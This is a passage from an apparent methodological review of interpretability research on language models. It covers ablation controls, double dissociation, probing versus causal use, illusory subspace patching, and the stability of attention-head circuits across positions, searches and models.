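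| Task and model | Heads chosen | Effect of removal | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, OLMoE | Name movers | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
| Two names, OLMo | S-inhibition | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 |
| Sequences, Pythia | Current-token | −38 | −21.0 ± 29.5 |
| Sequences, OLMo | Current-token | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 |

The name movers in OLMoE clearly matter more than random heads. The result for sequences in Pythia is much less convincing, because the effect of removing random sets of heads ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 73, nearly twice the loss from removing the chosen heads. In OLMo, all five heads chosen for the sequence task are in the first layer, where removing almost any five heads seriously harms performance.

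A single random control set is not enough. In the second row, Xu's original control raised accuracy by 5 points, which made the effect look entirely specific to the S-inhibition heads. With ten controls, their effect was about five times the random effect.

When researchers patch a direction instead of a head, a fair control is to patch a random direction that changes the vector by the same amount. Otherwise the chosen patch may have a larger effect only because it changes the vector more.

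### Double dissociation

If damage to a model ruins one ability and leaves another intact, the two abilities might depend on different parts, or the first might be harder and fail sooner under any damage. Finding damage elsewhere that does the reverse makes the second explanation unlikely. The two results together are called a double dissociation.

In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such a pattern in models that answer questions about images. They gave photographs of pairs of objects to two LLaVA-1.5 models and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. In the localisation task, the model had to give the coordinates of a box around an object. In the relation task, it had to say whether one object was, for example, to the left of the other or behind it.

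In one experiment, researchers replaced the image tokens that showed the target object with an average image vector. Qwen's accuracy at locating the object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but its accuracy on spatial relations fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Replacing the same number of random image tokens had little effect on either task. However, drawing an accurate box requires more detail than telling left from right, so this one-way dissociation doesn't by itself show that the tasks use different parts of the model.

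To test the heads, Liu and colleagues edited the target object out of some photographs. They patched one head at a time from the run on the original photograph into the run on the edited one, and for each task ranked the heads by how much of the lost performance each restored. The top ten heads for localisation and the top ten for relations had only two or three in common, depending on the model.

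Liu and colleagues then set heads to zero in order of importance. Localisation declined fastest when they removed localisation heads, and relation accuracy declined fastest when they removed relation heads. This crossover is evidence for some specialisation, but it is not a clean double dissociation, because removing the localisation heads also greatly reduced accuracy on relations. They suggest that the tasks share an early stage in which the model finds the objects, followed by more specialised processing.

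The controls were also weaker than random heads would have been, because the comparison heads were those with the least importance or with negative scores. The smaller LLaVA model answered only 25% of the four-option relation questions correctly, the same as guessing, so its relation heads are hard to interpret.

To test whether a model selects a position and writes its token with separate circuits, an experimenter would need a separate measure for each step. They could measure selection by the attention weight on the correct position, and writing by how much the model raises the logit of that position's token when attention is fixed there. If the circuits are separate, one intervention should lower only the selection measure, and another should lower only the writing measure.

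### Information that a model holds but does not use

A classifier can often read a signal from a model's vectors even when the model doesn't use that signal to produce its answer. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic, where the possible intermediate steps are known in advance.

They trained three small transformers to find one digit of a number in another base. The number 255 in base 16, for instance, has two digits, each worth 15. For a number *N*, a base *B* and a digit place *D* counted from zero on the right, the answer is

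⌊*N*/*B*ᴰ⌋ mod *B*.

The formula suggests first calculating *B*ᴰ, then dividing *N* by it, rounding down and taking the remainder after dividing by *B*. The models were right on 99.83% of new combinations of number and base. At the token for *D*, which follows *N* and *B* in the test prompts, linear classifiers could predict *B*ᴰ almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variation in the quotient *N*/*B*ᴰ. The model therefore seemed to calculate the quotient at this token and pass it to the answer.

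To test this, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the answer positions read at the token for *D*. They took the replacements from donor prompts that differed from the original in only one of the three numbers. When only *N* or only *B* differed, the model always kept its original answer. When only *D* differed, it gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. If this route carried the quotient, a change in any of the three numbers should have affected the answer, but only a change in *D* did.

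Classifiers could also decode some of the intermediate values from untrained networks, though often less accurately. In the trained models, a search for a small set of sufficient connections found mostly separate routes for *N*, *B* and *D* that met at the answer positions.

The same design would work for position and token signals, with one donor that changes only the order of the names and another that changes only the names. Darade and Thorat replaced keys and values together, so testing selection and writing would require patching keys and values separately.

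### Directions that open an unused path

Patching a direction can change a model's output even if the model does not normally use that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* illustrates the problem with a network that has three hidden units and outputs its input. For an input of *x*, the units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output and the second is always zero, so the output normally depends only on the third.

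We can now patch along a direction made of equal parts of the first two units. If the original input is 1 and the donor's is 3, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. This is the donor's answer, although the patch did not change the third unit. The two runs differed in the first unit, and the patch moved part of that difference into the second unit, which is normally inactive but can affect the output.

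The same thing can happen in GPT-2 small. The researchers trained two directions to carry the position signal in the two-name task, one in the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP and one in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on what later components read. In the table, a fall of more than 100% means the model scores the wrong name higher on average, and a negative fall means it does slightly better than before.

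| What was patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, but patching the whole layer had none of the expected effect. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when its disconnected part, which can't affect the layer's output, was removed. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Hidden units in MLP layers are especially prone to this problem. The layer in this experiment has 3,072 hidden units and writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the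 dimensions in its hidden space can't affect the output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. A test for such illusions could then reject explanations that the test's own proponents consider sound. Wu and colleagues attribute the illusions found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated.

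The three-unit network partly supports their objection. The original paper acknowledges that describing the network's hidden space with different axes can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the answer. In GPT-2 small, the same change of axes would have to mix the activations of different components, so the original interpretation is more plausible there. The drop from 46.7% to 13.5% is a reason to run both checks before claiming that a direction carries position or token identity, whether or not "illusion" is the right word.

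### Attention patterns and causal roles

Researchers often look for the attention heads in a circuit by checking where each head attends. Xu tested whether this method works in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, using four tasks. In one task, the models had to complete prompts such as "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in".

In Pythia, the five heads that scored highest for attending to the right city hindered the task. Removing all five raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and removing any one of them also helped. Four of the five mainly attended to the first token of the text. They gave the right city only about 1.2 to 1.4 times as much attention as the wrong one.

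Xu tried filtering out heads that mainly attend to the first token. In Pythia, removing the five best remaining heads lowered accuracy by 16 points, which is consistent with those heads helping. In OLMo, the same filter excluded the heads that mattered, and removing the heads chosen in their place had almost no effect. No simple rule about attention patterns worked in both models.

Xu recommends removing each head individually to see whether it helps or hinders, and says that a group's effect is roughly the sum of these effects. The effects of the five Pythia heads don't add up this way. Removing each one alone raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points, which would sum to at least 65, but removing all five raised it by 37. Accuracy started at 49%, so it could not have risen by more than 51 points. This is another case where the accuracy scale creates an interaction.

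A head's attention pattern can also get a high score for the wrong reason. Successor heads in the sequence task should attend to the current token, but Pythia's highest-scoring head put only 7% of its attention there and 91% on the previous token. It scored highest because it put so little attention on the remaining tokens.

### Circuits that differ between positions

Automatic methods for finding circuits estimate how much each connection between components contributes to an answer. They usually add up a connection's scores over all token positions, which can hide a connection whose effect varies by position. Suppose one connection scores +4 at the final token and −4 at the second "John", while another scores +0.5 at ten positions. The totals are 0 and 5, so a search would discard the first connection even though it has the larger effect at each position where it acts.

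Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured two problems with combining connection scores across positions in GPT-2 small's two-name task. Letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the connections in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when a single method ranked connections on different parts of the data. Ranking connections by their total score over all positions, instead of their largest score at any one position, changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between parts of the data.

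One method scores each connection separately at each position. To handle prompts of different lengths, it divides each one into labelled spans, so "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both count as the subject. In three tasks, the resulting circuits reproduced the model's answers with fewer connections than circuits that ignored position.

This approach is well suited to studying selection and writing because it separately scores the connections through a head's queries, keys and values. Researchers could use these scores to test whether the components that supply a head's keys also supply its values. The scores are gradient-based approximations, so researchers would have to confirm the result by patching the connections directly.

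The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, which complicates tests that move an item. If the spans are labelled "correct name" and "repeated name", swapping the names changes their order. Labelling them "first name" and "second name" keeps the order fixed but averages over the two roles. Finding a separate circuit for each order would avoid both problems.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

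If a search finds one circuit on prompts that vary position and a different one on prompts that vary the token, the difference may come from the search itself. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by keeping a task the same and changing only how common its tokens were.

The models had to copy a target token from a random sequence. They read five tokens, the target, ten other tokens and the first five again, and then had to produce the target. The researchers drew tokens from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture, and tested five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. To find a circuit, an algorithm removed the connections that made little difference to a model's output. Three searches for each combination of model and token set gave 75 circuits.

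The frequency bands did not need different mechanisms, even though circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections found for only one band and added them to those common to every band and the mixture. These additions raised accuracy on other tokens by 81% to 97% as much as on the band they came from, so the different connections had much the same effect. In all but the smallest model, connections found for at least three of the five sets of tokens were enough to recover 99% of the full circuits' accuracy.

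Repeating the search within one band also changed the circuit. In Pythia 1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three searches, yet the circuits worked about equally well on the data from one another's searches. Low overlap between a "position circuit" and a "token circuit" is therefore weak evidence that they are separate unless it is clearly lower than the overlap between repeated searches for the same circuit. A transfer test is more direct. If the circuits are separate, neither should restore the other's signal.

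When testing a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection from its components, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It could also make two circuits look identical when they use the same heads through different connections.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) found the same ambiguity in networks small enough to check every possible explanation. As Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the study, the networks were trained on Boolean functions, and several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour without error. A single circuit could also have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network under intervention. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with network size.

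Suppose head A steers attention and head C copies the name, while head B can do both jobs alone. A search that keeps A and C finds separate components, and a search that keeps only B finds a shared one. Both circuits give the right answer, so comparing their accuracy wouldn't show which one the model uses. Patching A's steering signal in the full model, without patching B, would show how much the model relies on each route.

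### New templates and other models

A result may also depend on the template or the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that different templates for the two-name task produce systematically different circuits within GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Changing the template can change the order of the names, so these may be real differences in mechanism, unlike the differences between frequency bands.

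Differences between models are even larger. Xu tested 12 combinations of task and model, and no two shared both the same most important group of heads and a similar effect size. In OLMoE, previous-token heads mattered most in three of the four tasks. Xu suggests this may be typical of models that send each token through only some of their MLP units, but the evidence is thin because OLMoE was the only such model tested.

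Xu tested only one trained copy of each model, so some of the variation may be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, Xu trained a small model six times with different random starting weights, and different heads became induction heads each time. Replications should therefore check whether patching the position signal redirects the answer in the same way, even if different heads carry it in each model.
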